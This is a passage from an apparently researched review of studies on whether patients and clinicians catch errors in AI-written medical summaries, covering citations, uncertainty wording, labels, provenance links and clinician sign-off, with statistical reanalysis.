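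People also seem to ignore most references in commercial chatbots. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, had 12 undergraduates use nine chatbots to answer set questions, such as why leaves change color in the fall. They told the students to judge the accuracy of each answer but didn't mention references. On every chatbot, the students hovered over or clicked fewer than 25% of references. ChatGPT had the highest rates, at about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. Satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5, even for chatbots with poor references. Qwen's references scored 2.27 out of 4 for accuracy, and ChatGPT's scored 3.25.

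With only 12 students and chatbot versions from July 2025, the exact percentages mean little. But these students had been asked to judge accuracy, which nobody asks patients to do. Users can learn something about a chatbot from how many references it gives, but less about a single answer. ChatGPT and Claude gave about ten references per answer and had the best references overall, while Hunyuan-TurboS gave four and had the worst. But Claude gave exactly ten every time, probably because of a fixed setting, according to Ouyang and Narechania, so the number can't help a user tell a well-supported Claude answer from a poorly supported one.

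A citation cannot reveal an omission, because it is attached to a sentence in the summary. The woman in the invented example could open the citation for every sentence and still not learn about the nodule. An outside web page also cannot confirm most of what the summary says. It can confirm that amlodipine treats high blood pressure, but not that her doctor raised the dose to 10 mg. Provenance links at least lead to the right document, her own record.

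### Length

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested whether longer explanations make AI answers more convincing. The 301 participants read AI answers to exam-style multiple-choice questions or trivia questions and estimated the probability that each answer was right. In one experiment, some answers gave no reasons, only a statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]," while others included a short explanation of roughly 30 words or a long one of roughly 60 to 120.

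The longer the explanation, the more confident people were in the answer. To find out whether the confidence was deserved, the researchers calculated

$$\text{AUC} = P(C_{\text{right}} > C_{\text{wrong}})$$

where $C_{\text{right}}$ is a participant's confidence in a randomly chosen correct answer and $C_{\text{wrong}}$ is the same person's confidence in a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1. Participants scored 0.57 with no explanation and 0.54 with long ones, so the extra text made them more confident but no better at telling right from wrong. The models' own internal probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78. The models therefore had useful information about which answers were doubtful, and their ordinary explanations mostly failed to convey it.

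Participants who had multiple-choice questions also gave their own answer, which matched the AI's 82% of the time. When the two answers differed, the participant's was right less often than the AI's (33% against 39%).

These were general questions, and the extra text gave reasons for an answer. In a record summary, extra text usually adds content, so a patient could learn a little about omissions from the summary's length. Physicians rated Rust and colleagues' longer versions of discharge summaries as complete more often than the shorter ones, but they did not rate them as correct more often. To judge completeness by length, though, the patient would have to know how much there was to summarize, because 300 words is plenty for the seven-line note in the invented example but very little for a hospital stay with 580 sentences of notes.

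### Expressions of uncertainty

People respond to how sure an AI sounds. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that people relied on an answer 92% of the time when it began "I'm completely sure it's", but never when it began "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's". Small changes in wording also mattered. Reliance was 52% for "I'm pretty sure" and 84% for "I'm pretty confident".

The best evidence on medical questions comes from Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*. They gave 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no questions about medical facts and let them use the internet. Most participants also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine that got four of the eight right. In two groups, half of the AI's answers included an expression of uncertainty.

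| What participants saw | Their correct answers |
|---|---|
| AI answers with no uncertainty | 63.9% |
| AI answers, half with "I'm not sure, but..." or similar | 72.8% |
| AI answers, half with "It's not clear, but..." or similar | 67.9% |
| No AI answers | 74.2% |

Only the first-person wording produced a statistically significant improvement over AI answers that expressed no uncertainty. It reduced over-reliance but did not eliminate it. When the AI was wrong, people who saw first-person uncertainty on some answers were right 52.0% of the time if the AI's answer expressed doubt and 43.6% of the time if it did not.

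The people who did best had no AI at all, and nearly all of them searched the internet. This was partly because the AI was wrong so often. When it was right, seeing its answer (with no uncertainty) raised accuracy from 77.9% to 88.5%, a gain of 10.6 points. When it was wrong, accuracy fell from 64.7% to 33.0%, a loss of 31.7 points. If the AI is right a fraction $a$ of the time, the average effect of seeing its answers is

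$$10.6\,a - 31.7\,(1 - a)$$

percentage points, which is positive only if $a$ is above about 0.75. This is a rough estimate, since people who noticed that an AI was usually right might rely on it differently. It does show that an AI can be right well over half the time and still leave people worse off than a web search would.

The researchers in this experiment assigned the expressions of uncertainty at random, so the wording did not track accuracy. It still helped, because any reason for doubt is useful when half the answers are wrong. With a much more accurate AI, random doubt would mostly put people off correct answers. Steyvers and colleagues found that people became better at judging which answers were right when the wording matched the model's internal confidence. Their own answers to the questions did not improve, presumably because knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't supply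 the correct one.

More detailed displays of uncertainty can backfire. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, half of them wrong. When the display highlighted individual words that the model had been less sure of, people agreed with the AI 73.0% of the time, compared with 67.4% when no uncertainty was shown. Another group saw a diagram of the model's arguments with an uncertainty score for each. They clicked on links for 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% without the diagram, perhaps because the diagram made the answers look already checked. None of the displays made people's answers significantly more accurate, which may be partly because models' estimates of their own uncertainty are often too low. A word's probability also measures how predictable the word is, not whether the claim is true.

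The click rate without any display was much higher than in the study of commercial chatbots. The questions were medical, and the links and a search box were beside the answer, so people may check more when checking is easy and the subject seems important. But they overestimate how much they check. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, participants said they had used the links for about two-thirds of the questions but had clicked on one for only about a third. One explained that if a link's title gave the same answer as the AI, "then I assumed it was the right answer".

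Expressions of uncertainty are ambiguous in a medical summary. In "ibuprofen may have affected your kidneys", the "may" could be the doctor's doubt, copied faithfully from the note, or the AI's doubt about what the note says. The doctor's doubt is a reason to repeat the blood test, while the AI's doubt is a reason to read the note, but the patient can't tell which it is. A sentence without "may" is also misleading if readers take it as certain, as they would with the distorted ibuprofen sentence in the invented example. And when a summary omits a finding, there is no wording to highlight or qualify. The summary could include a warning such as "I'm not sure this is complete", but that would be true of almost any summary.

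### Medical answers of low accuracy

Some researchers have asked lay readers to judge medical answers that physicians consider poor. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) collected 150 patient questions and doctors' replies from HealthTap, an online health platform, and had GPT-3 answer the same questions. Four physicians rated the AI answers, and the researchers classed 56% as high accuracy and 44% as low. NEJM AI published the study in 2025 as *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*.

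In one experiment, 96 people rated a mixture of these answers without knowing who had written them. The ratings are averages on a scale from 1 to 5, except in the first row.

| Rating | Doctors' answers | High-accuracy AI | Low-accuracy AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called the answer valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthy | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Complete and satisfactory | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
| Would follow the advice | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |

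People rated the low-accuracy answers only slightly lower than the high-accuracy ones, with no significant difference from the doctors' answers. In a separate experiment, participants guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer and were right about half the time, about what chance would produce. They were about as confident when wrong as when right.

The comparison with doctors is less damning than it sounds. The doctors' answers were brief online replies, some carelessly typed, and six physicians who did not know the sources found no significant difference in accuracy between the doctors' answers and the AI's. The "low-accuracy" category was also loose enough to include an answer that two of the four physicians called accurate, if the third said "maybe" and the fourth "no". The four physicians knew that an AI had written the answers, and Shekar and colleagues found that physicians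 rated AI answers lower when they knew the source. Some of the "low-accuracy" answers may therefore have been reasonable. Even so, lay readers barely noticed a difference that the four physicians considered substantial.

Clarity may have influenced the participants, who said they understood the AI answers better than the doctors' (about 4.5 against 4.0), whether the AI answers were high or low in accuracy. If people assume an answer is good because it is easy to understand, the plain language that makes summaries useful to patients could also make mistakes in them more convincing. Tests of health products often don't separate clarity from accuracy. In *Medical Knowledge Simplification for Patients in the Era of LLMs*, Kafle, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked ten people to rate simplified answers about diabetes for clarity, trustworthiness and satisfaction, but not to check their accuracy.

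Of the measures in these experiments, the completeness ratings come closest to measuring omissions. Lay readers can judge whether an answer covered everything they expected, but not whether it left out something they had never heard of.

### Labels and warnings

A label such as "reviewed by a doctor" could be a much better cue than length or confident wording, but readers don't seem to give it much weight. If the doctor compared the summary with the record, the label would be evidence that the summary is accurate and complete.

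Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, showed 2,280 people the same medical advice under different labels. Some read that it came from a doctor, some that it came from an AI, and some that it came from an AI and was revised by a doctor. People rated the advice as more reliable under the doctor label than under either of the others, and they trusted the AI's advice no more when they read that a doctor had revised it. In the second of the two experiments, people were also less willing to follow the advice if they believed an AI was involved. The differences were small, at around 0.3 standard deviations. ChatGPT had drafted all the advice and a physician had edited and checked it, so people trusted the advice less under the accurate label than when they were falsely told that a doctor had written it alone.

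Shekar and colleagues found a similar effect when they labelled answers "Doctor", "AI" or "Doctor assisted by AI". People trusted high-accuracy AI answers most when they were labelled "Doctor", but the label had no significant effect on trust in low-accuracy answers. *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (Sun, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 142 people that varied the true source and the label separately. People trusted text written by a language model more than text written by health professionals. They also trusted text more when it was labelled as a professional's work, whoever had written it. Readers apparently prefer the way AI writes but trust a text less when they think an AI wrote it, and neither tendency depends on whether the text is correct.

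A general warning about AI applies equally to right and wrong answers. In a study of 500 people, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, compared a standard disclaimer with a series of cards explaining the risks of language models. The cards reduced trust in AI health information by 0.45 standard deviations, and cards written specifically about health reduced it further. Trust fell more among people who knew less about AI, who were the most trusting without the cards, and this is useful if they trust AI too much. But the cards did not make people more confident about deciding when to rely on AI, and they made people who disliked analytical thinking less confident.

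A short disclaimer may have even less effect. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* reports an experiment, not about medicine, in which a disclaimer had no significant effect on trust in AI-generated information. OpenAI gives more specific advice, which is to check important details against the original record, but it doesn't tell patients which details to check.

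### Other people's questions

Many of these participants judged answers that had no bearing on their own lives. Shekar and colleagues asked people to imagine that they were the patient, and Reis and colleagues had them read other people's exchanges. Ding and colleagues let people ask their own questions, but the questions could be about any subject and the answers weren't based on a medical record. Kim and colleagues point out that people may behave differently when they look up their own symptoms.

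It is hard to say whether patients would notice more or fewer errors than people paid a few dollars to answer trivia questions. Patients have more reason to check, and they can recognize a medication they stopped taking without citations or labels. But they may also be tired, frightened or hoping for good news, and a clear, reassuring summary could be harder to doubt when it is about them. To find out, a researcher would have to show patients AI summaries of their own records, vary the citations, length, wording or labels, and count how many real errors they notice in each version.

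Such an experiment would also need a different measure of over-reliance. Kim and colleagues and Villavicencio and colleagues measured how often people agreed with the AI, which works when a question has one right answer. But a patient could correctly agree with every sentence in a summary that leaves out a nodule.

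## Links from each phrase of the summary to the record

Provenance links connect phrases in a summary to the passages of the patient's record that should support them. In a small experiment with mostly older readers, such links raised the share of correct answers about faulty summaries from 12.5% to 70%. But experiments with other kinds of text have had mixed results, and links help much less with omissions than with false statements.

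### How software makes the links

Kambhamettu and colleagues built an interface they call "traceable text", which shows the summary and the doctor's note side by side. Most phrases in the summary have a light blue background. When the reader moves the mouse over one, the matching passage in the note turns blue. The links also work in the other direction, so a reader puzzled by a term in the note can find the plain words for it in the summary.

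The software uses three successive requests to have GPT-4 summarize the note, split the summary into the smallest possible claims, and match each claim to a passage in the note. In the invented example, "your doctor is raising your amlodipine from 5 mg to 10 mg a day" would be one claim, matched to line 6.

GPT-4 chooses the linked passages only after it has written the summary, so a link does not necessarily show which part of the note it drew on. Kambhamettu and colleagues therefore call the links "synthetic". This hardly matters to a patient checking whether the record supports a statement, because a supporting passage is good evidence however GPT-4 arrived at its wording. It matters more in a long record that repeats the same fact in several documents. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) notes that an answer can then have several equally good sources.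 If four old notes list amlodipine at 5 mg and the newest lists 10 mg, a link to an old note would seem to confirm an outdated dose.

Clinicians checked 159 links for ten notes. They judged 129 (81%) completely correct, 18 (11%) slightly off in meaning and 12 (8%) wrong, or about one per summary. Some wrong links led to only one of two relevant sentences. Most came from false statements in the summary, which no passage could support, so links are least reliable for the statements readers most need to check.

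A poor match between a phrase and its linked line can still expose an error. One GPT-4 summary mentioned extra tests to monitor the patient's blood pressure, but the linked line described her hypertension as stable and contained nothing about tests. A reader who compares the two can spot the mistake, but some may take the mere presence of a link as confirmation.

*Sentence-Level Provenance for AI Medical Record Summarization in a Click-to-Inspect Interface* (Parambath, Pulpo and Hartman, 2026) describes another method. The software turns each sentence into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then links each summary sentence to the most similar sentence in the note. It counts a match as "verified" if the similarity is at least 0.70, where 1 is the maximum. But similar sentences can still disagree. *Attributable by Construction* (Guan, 2026) reports that "30 killed" and "47 killed"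 score as similar in this kind of comparison. Presumably, a summary that lists 10 mg of amlodipine would also score as similar to a note that lists 5 mg.

Guan's own system, built to summarize several news articles at once, links claims to passages before it writes the summary. A language model extracts claims from the articles, each with a word-for-word quotation, and an ordinary program discards any claim whose quotation it can't find in the article. The model then writes the summary from a selection of the remaining claims and tags each sentence with the ones it used. The program discards any sentence without a valid tag, so every remaining sentence links to a real passage.

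Adding the links first guarantees that each linked passage exists, but the model can still misread the passage, so it may not support the sentence. Guan compared this with adding the links afterwards and found that linking first did not improve accuracy. The system also flags contradictions between sources, which would be useful when one note in a medical record lists a penicillin allergy and another says the patient has taken penicillin safely.

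### Twenty readers and eight summaries

Kambhamettu and colleagues tested traceable text over video calls with 21 people, 16 of them from a university's patient and family advisory council. The median age was 60, and one person did not finish. Each participant first answered questions about four summaries that contained real GPT-4 errors, two with links and two without. They then did the same with four summaries that physicians had verified. The notes were about strangers with heart disease. Each question had five options, and an answer counted as correct only if the reader ticked exactly the right ones, so a random guess had about a 3% chance of being correct.

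The published percentages correspond to these numbers of correct answers:

| Summaries | Without links | With links |
|---|---|---|
| With errors | 5 of 40 (12.5%) | 28 of 40 (70%) |
| Verified | 30 of 40 (75%) | 36 of 40 (90%) |

Links also saved time on the summaries with errors, where readers took an average of 1.8 minutes per question with links and 2.9 minutes without. The improvement on verified summaries was not statistically significant (p = 0.08).

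Readers without links had the note too, so giving patients the record alongside the summary may not be enough to protect them from errors. The questions don't seem to have been impossibly hard, since readers without links got 75% right on the verified summaries. Readers without links scored 62.5 points lower on the faulty summaries than on the verified ones, while readers with links scored 20 points lower. This comparison is rough, because the questions were different, the verified summaries always came second, and readers knew experts had checked them.

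The researchers compared the 5 and 28 correct answers with a chi-squared test, which gave 27.3. That test treats all 80 answers as independent, but each person gave two answers in each condition, and someone who got one right was probably more likely to get the other right. A standard correction divides the result by the "design effect":

$$\chi^2_{\text{adj}} = \frac{\chi^2}{1 + (m - 1)\rho}$$

Here $m$ is the number of answers per person in each condition and $\rho$ is the correlation between them. In the worst case, with $m = 2$ and $\rho = 1$, the result falls to 13.6, which still gives a p-value of about 0.0002. The links almost certainly helped these readers with these questions. How well they would work for other errors is much less certain, because the result depends on four faulty summaries.

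The questions also gave readers a lot of help. Kambhamettu and colleagues designed them so that answering required noticing and resolving a disagreement between the summary and the note, so readers knew which part of the summary to check. A patient at home has about 16 links and no question to guide her. If she checks three at random and recognizes an error 70% of the time when she reaches it, she has about a 13% chance of catching a single false statement. She may do better by choosing statements that look odd or important, but 70% may be too high for someone reading without a question.

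In the last part of the study, which was closer to reading at home, participants spent five to ten minutes with one of their own notes and an AI summary of it. Only three tried every link. Two participants used the links mainly to check whether the summary was accurate, and others used them to look up details or understand jargon. One found an error in the note itself. Twenty said they would use the interface to read their notes in future.

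Readers got 35 of 40 questions about the faulty summaries wrong without links and 12 wrong with them, but their confidence in their answers did not differ significantly. Readers without links evidently did not notice that they were going wrong. This is a problem for any check that patients have to start themselves, because they may never feel unsure enough to use it.

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, people who saw AI answers without sources or explanations were more confident when the answer was wrong than when it was right (4.92 against 4.55). The researchers attributed this to their deliberate choice of difficult questions, so the finding may not apply to most summaries.

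No one appears to have published a follow-up that tests whether patients catch errors with such links. In the closest later study on medical records, by Parambath and colleagues, 46 clinicians and medical students tried sentence-level links on made-up patient charts. They gave the interface an average usability score of 86 out of 100, and several said it saved them from searching through whole notes. But the researchers, some of whom work for the summarization company Abstractive Health, did not test whether participants found errors.

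### Links that made errors more convincing

In a larger experiment, links had the opposite effect on error detection. In *HoT* (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025), 63 students judged whether AI answers to arithmetic and reading questions were right, with two minutes at most for each answer. Half of the answers in the pool were wrong. Some students saw colored highlights that matched facts in the answer to facts in the question, and the others saw the same answers without highlights.

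The highlights cut the average time from 62 to 47 seconds. Students with highlights accepted 84% of the right answers, compared with 79% without, but they also accepted 45% of the wrong answers, compared with 28% without.

By these figures, highlights improve students' overall accuracy if more than about 75% of the AI's answers are right. Most statements in a medical summary are right, so links like these could help patients judge more accurately on average while also leading them to accept more errors. That would be a bad trade for a patient if doubting a correct statement means an extra minute of reading, while accepting a wrong one means missing a dose of medication.

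The results probably differ because the errors were in different places. In traceable text, the linked passage could contradict the summary directly. In the arithmetic problems, an answer could use every fact from the question correctly and still go wrong in the calculation, so the highlights drew attention to the parts that were right. Medical summaries can contain this kind of error too. For example, "Your doctor raised your amlodipine because ibuprofen has affected your kidneys" would have good links for the higher dose and for the ibuprofen, but nothing in the note supports the stated reason for the increase.

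Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, tested plain passages without highlights. They asked 162 members of the public to check AI answers about three articles on endangered animals. One group had the full article for each answer, another had the three paragraphs that best matched it, and a third had an explanation written by an AI. About 30% of the answers were wrong. The researchers report overall accuracy and how often people accepted an answer, and from these one can estimate the share of wrong answers that people caught:

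$$d = \frac{\text{accuracy} - \text{acceptance} + 0.3}{0.6}$$

| What people saw | Seconds per correct judgement | Wrong answers caught | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 | 74% | 91% |
| Three paragraphs | 33 | 81% | 84% |
| AI explanation | 25 | 41% | 98% |

People with the three paragraphs were faster than those with the full article and caught at least as many errors, although they also rejected more correct answers. The AI explanation made people much more likely to accept wrong answers. The result for the paragraphs is encouraging for provenance links, which also show the reader original text and leave the judgement to her. But many of the wrong answers were entirely wrong, such as "Alberta, Canada" for a study in Scotland, and a missing "possibly" is much harder to spot. For answers that were lists or summaries, people with the full article were the most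 accurate, though their lead over the group with paragraphs was not statistically significant.

The most favorable results come from *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (Law, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study that used statistics about visits to an online shop. Its system lets a reader point at a figure to see the steps used to calculate it. In the second experiment, 90 people rated ten statements, four of them wrong, from −3 (very inaccurate) to 3 (very accurate).

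| Explanation | Correct statements | Wrong statements |
|---|---|---|
| Links to the calculation | 2.79 | −2.17 |
| Program code | 2.40 | 0.03 |
| None | 1.11 | 1.63 |

Links apparently helped people to believe correct statements and reject wrong ones, which is what a patient needs, but the interface also marked the wrong figures and the discrepancy in the calculation in red. The experiment therefore can't show how participants would have done with links alone. Software would need an automated checker to find the errors in a medical summary before it could mark them in the same way. Law and colleagues also caution that they measured how accurate statements seemed, not whether people made better decisions.

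A program that calculates a number can store the steps as it runs and link the number to them, but a language model that paraphrases a doctor's note leaves no comparable list of steps.

### Skimming

Links can save time partly because people read less of the source. *EndoExtract* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes software that copies details from ultrasound reports on endometriosis into a table and highlights the source sentence for each entry that calls for interpretation. At a workshop with four specialists, one participant said that checking every item was unnecessary because the highlights made it possible to skim. Another concern raised there was that highlighting could give "false reassurance" and lead people to miss errors. The workshop did not measure this effect, but the concern is consistent with what happened to the students who saw highlighted answers.

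Kambhamettu and colleagues warn of similar risks for traceable text, where links could make reading shallower, discourage people from reading the whole note and, when wrong, make a false statement look better supported than it is.

More detailed links don't necessarily make people check more. In *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026), 26 NASA researchers and engineers edited AI-written text about four scientific papers. They had ordinary links to the source text for one task, and for the other an interface that matched individual claims in the AI's answers to claims in the papers. With the detailed interface, their trust in the AI fell from 4.22 to 3.68 on a seven-point scale, but they kept about as much of its text (0.75 against 0.73, where 1 means no edits). Many blamed a lack of time, since they had about 20 minutes per task and the software was slow. One wrote that the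 short deadline had made them depend on the AI more. Patients have no such deadline, but they lack the researchers' training in checking sources.

### What links reveal about omissions

All the faulty summaries in the traceable text experiment contained statements that contradicted the note or went beyond it. None of the questions tested whether readers noticed omissions, the most common kind of error in medical summaries, so the rise to 70% doesn't show that links help readers find them.

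Like a citation, a link starts from something in the summary, so it can't lead directly to something the summary leaves out. A link to a neighboring fact can sometimes lead the reader there by accident. If the woman in the invented example points at "The scan found no kidney stone", the interface highlights "no stone" in line 4, and the next words in the note are "Incidental 7 mm RLL lung nodule". She might read on and ask what they mean. If the nodule appeared only in a separate radiology report, no link would bring her near it.

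Traceable text lets readers look for omissions. Holding down the Option key highlights every passage in the note that is linked to the summary, so any unhighlighted passage is probably missing from the summary. In the seven-line note, the nodule would be unhighlighted, but so would "No new complaints", and the interface would not mark the nodule as more important.

This view would be almost useless to a patient with a longer record. If a summary covered the same share of the notes as the clinicians' accounts that Lin and colleagues studied, about 370 of the 580 sentences in the notes from a typical hospital stay would have no link, and the patient would have to judge how important each one was.

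Martin-Boyle and colleagues used the reader's question to shorten such a list. Their interface selects the claims in the papers that are relevant to the question and shows those missing from the AI's answer on red cards headed "Claims omitted from answer". This could work for a patient who asks what her scan showed, because the nodule is clearly relevant. It would work less well for someone who asks only for a summary of her visit, since almost everything in the note is relevant to that request.

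In the traceable text study, two participants noticed passages in the note that they wanted to understand but that the summary did not cover, and three asked for a way to select such a passage and get an explanation. This would help a patient who reads the word "nodule" in the note and doesn't understand it, but it would not help a patient who never reads that part of the note.

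## Clinician review before the patient reads

Hospitals can use *clinician sign-off*, in which a health professional reviews and approves an AI summary before the patient receives it, so that the patient doesn't have to check it. Many hospital projects rely on this step. For example, Imperial College London's *Could AI improve discharge summaries* describes a study of 1,294 hospital stays. For half of them, GPT-4o mini wrote a draft that a clinician had to review before signing.

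Clinicians know far more than patients, but they have little time, and the drafts usually read well. In the studies so far, clinicians removed most fabrications but missed many other errors. California law and US federal device rules still give weight to a clinician's review, or to the opportunity for one.

### A trial in a children's emergency department

The best test of sign-off in real care is a randomized trial from a paediatric emergency department, posted as a preprint on medRxiv in October 2026 under the title *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026). Researchers randomly assigned 153 children who were going home to one of two kinds of discharge document. Staff assembled one kind from standard templates. For the other, a language model running on the hospital's own computers wrote a draft, which a doctor edited and signed. The analysis covered 117 children,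 58 of whom had AI drafts.

Doctors changed 48 of the 58 drafts. How many errors they fixed depended heavily on the kind of error:

| Error in the AI draft | Number | Fixed | Left in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported addition | 22 | 18 (82%) | 4 |
| Wrongly expanded abbreviation | 22 | 6 (27%) | 16 |

The unsupported additions are fabrications, while the wrong expansions are distortions of abbreviations that are in the record. With only 22 errors of each kind, the true rates could be about 61% to 93% for additions and 13% to 48% for abbreviations. These ranges don't overlap, so the difference is probably real. However, the ranges are calculated as if the errors were independent, and one careless or careful doctor could account for several.

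The number of edits does not reveal this difference. A hospital that knew only that doctors had changed 83% of the drafts might conclude that they were checking thoroughly. Yesil recommends comparing the model's unedited drafts with the signed versions, which shows what the doctors left in as well as what they changed.

None of the discrepancies in the final records for doctors was serious in its likely consequences, according to the trial's ratings. This is reassuring, but 58 AI-assisted records are too few to rule out rare disasters. If a fraction $p$ of such records had a serious error, the chance of seeing none in 58 would be

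$$(1 - p)^{58}$$

which is still 5% when $p$ is 0.05. The true rate could therefore be as high as one in 20.

Families understood the visit about equally well with either document. The researchers measured how closely a family's understanding at follow-up matched the record, and the groups differed by −0.01 (95% confidence interval −0.12 to 0.10). If the score runs from 0 to 1, as seems likely, the AI drafts could have reduced understanding by up to 12 percentage points or raised it by up to 10. The measure is also awkward because, if the researchers used the signed record as the standard, a family that correctly repeated a wrongly expanded abbreviation would have scored well.

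Yesil's account gives no count of omissions, the most common kind of error in medical summaries, so it does not show how well these doctors dealt with them.

### Why doctors caught one kind of error and not the other

A doctor who has just examined a child can catch many fabrications in the draft from memory, without opening the note. For example, she can spot a mention of a referral she never made.

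A wrongly expanded abbreviation is much harder for the doctor to notice. In an invented example, a child comes in with stomach pain and the note says "BS normal", meaning bowel sounds, but the draft says the breath sounds were normal. The doctor probably listened to both and heard nothing unusual, so the sentence matches her memory and reads like any other line in a discharge summary. To find the mistake, she has to check the draft against the abbreviation in the note, and she has no particular reason to do that for a sentence that looks fine. Yesil also attributes the result to doctors skimming past plausible but false expansions.

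Doctors often shorten AI drafts, which may also have contributed. Deleting a sentence removes a fabrication whether or not the doctor realized it was false, whereas correcting a wrongly expanded abbreviation usually requires noticing the error. Doctors may also have noticed some wrong expansions but left them because they seemed harmless, in which case the 27% understates how many they noticed.

Abbreviations matter more in a summary for patients than in a note for colleagues, because a doctor can work out what "BS" means from context, while a plain-language summary has to give one meaning. In the Dresden trials of plain-language documents, Hasani and colleagues planned to use a tool that routinely expands abbreviations and is built on Claude 3.5, a 2024 Anthropic model. A member of the study team, typically a physician or medically trained researcher, would then give each summary a "quick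 verification" to catch "any obvious errors or unsafe omissions", though a wrong expansion is often not obvious.

Parents can't easily make up for this. They were at the visit, so they may notice a referral that nobody mentioned to them, but few could tell that "breath sounds" should have been "bowel sounds". The doctors in this trial were therefore worst at finding the errors that most families would also miss, and did best at removing those that some families could have found themselves.

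The overall success of a review also depends on which errors the model makes. The doctors fixed 24 of the 44 errors, or 55%. Suppose a better model made only two unsupported additions but still got 22 abbreviations wrong. At the same catch rates, doctors would fix only about a third of its errors. Families would still be better off, with about 16 errors reaching them instead of 20, but sign-off would deserve less of the credit. (A better model would probably get fewer abbreviations wrong too. The one in the trial had to run on the hospital's own machines, and the strongest models can't.)

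### Edits that shortened the notes

Editing can also remove content that should have stayed. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, Song, Park and colleagues (2025) tested a small model at a large hospital in Seoul. The model was based on Meta's Llama 3, and they had trained it further on the hospital's own cases. Six emergency physicians manually wrote discharge notes for 50 past cases. After an hour's break, they edited AI drafts for the same cases in a different order. Three other emergency physicians then rated the manual notes, unedited drafts and edited drafts from 1 to 5 without knowing which was which.

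| Quality | Doctor alone | Unedited AI draft | Edited AI draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.03 | 4.34 | 4.23 |
| Correctness | 4.20 | 4.45 | 4.38 |
| Conciseness | 4.11 | 3.98 | 4.23 |
| Clinical usefulness | 3.85 | 4.16 | 4.17 |

The edits made the notes more concise but no more useful, and lowered their scores for completeness and correctness. These drops were statistically significant but small, and they may not be real. Each case had only one AI draft, so the raters saw it six times, each time alongside a different edited version, and may have begun to recognize it. When Song and colleagues counted only the first rating of each case, the edited and unedited drafts differed significantly only in conciseness. The raters also agreed rather poorly about correctness. The study therefore gives no sign that editing made the notes more complete or correct, and only weak evidence that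 it made them worse.

The researchers also checked the 50 drafts for specific errors and found one fabrication and six omissions. The fabrication described a splint and a dressing that the patient never received. Five of the six physicians removed it, and the one who left it in was the least experienced. This fits the pattern in the paediatric trial, though it is only one error.

To judge how much the omissions mattered, Song and colleagues looked at notes the same physicians had written by hand. Of the 36 relevant notes (six cases, six physicians), 21 left out the same item, and the researchers concluded that the missing items were unimportant. The other 15 included it, however, so physicians thought the item worth recording about 42% of the time. It would help to know whether those physicians put the item back when they edited the draft, but the researchers report this kind of check only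 for the fabrication.

The physicians may not have put much back. On a 0-to-1 measure of shared wording, their edited notes scored 0.83 against the AI drafts and 0.69 against their own handwritten notes. The difference was clear for five of the six physicians. The physicians mostly kept the draft's wording, even though they had recently decided for themselves what belonged in each note. This does not show that they also accepted the draft's choice of facts, since two notes can state the same facts in different words.

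The results reflect better on the AI drafts than on the editing. Edited drafts scored higher than handwritten notes on all four qualities, so a patient could be better off with a reviewed AI draft than with the note the doctor would otherwise have written. The company PHI Digital Healthcare helped fund the study, and its staff supplied the drafts and recorded the times but took no part in the ratings.

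### Replies to patients' messages

Doctors also use AI to draft replies to messages patients send through online portals. These replies go straight to the patient and often interpret something in the record, such as a test result.

Biro and colleagues (2025; summarized in PcMED Project, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*) simulated this task with 20 primary care doctors from 13 sites around Baltimore and Washington. Each doctor received 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, which they could edit before "sending." Four of the drafts contained factual errors or harmful omissions.

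On average, the doctors missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one of the 20 addressed all four. Each faulty draft was missed by at least 13 doctors and, given the average, by not many more, so one unusually difficult draft does not explain the result.

In a survey, 90% of the doctors agreed that the drafts were trustworthy, 75% that they were safe to use and 70% that they were accurate, although more than a fifth of the drafts they had seen were faulty. A doctor who trusts the drafts has little reason to compare them with the chart. Patients who can't check a summary may also trust a faulty one, but these doctors had the knowledge to find the errors.

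A simulation can underestimate or overestimate how well doctors catch errors. The doctors had no memory of these patients and no real patient to protect, so they may have been less careful than usual. But errors might be rarer than four in 18 in a real inbox, and doctors might stop looking for them, as people tend to do with things they rarely find.

*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that doctors in real-world pilots used few of the AI-drafted replies and nearly always had to edit the ones they did use. The drafts were generally longer than doctors' own replies, so many of the edits were presumably cuts. The paediatric trial showed that doctors can edit most drafts and still leave in most errors of a particular kind.

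### How long a careful check takes

The physicians in Seoul took a median of 32 seconds to edit and finish an AI draft, compared with 69.5 seconds to write a note by hand. At a normal reading speed of about 240 words a minute, a physician can read roughly 130 words in 32 seconds. That may be enough time to read a short discharge note, but not to compare it with the record as well.

When Kambhamettu and colleagues had physicians validate AI summaries for their experiment on provenance links, each summary and its note took 10 to 25 minutes, 19 to 47 times as long as the edits in Seoul. The tasks were not identical, because the physicians spent some of that time checking the links. Even so, few hospitals could spare anything close to that much physician time. A doctor who discharged 20 patients a day would need between three and eight hours for the checks alone. One ten-minute check would use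 up the time that AI saved on about 16 notes in Seoul.

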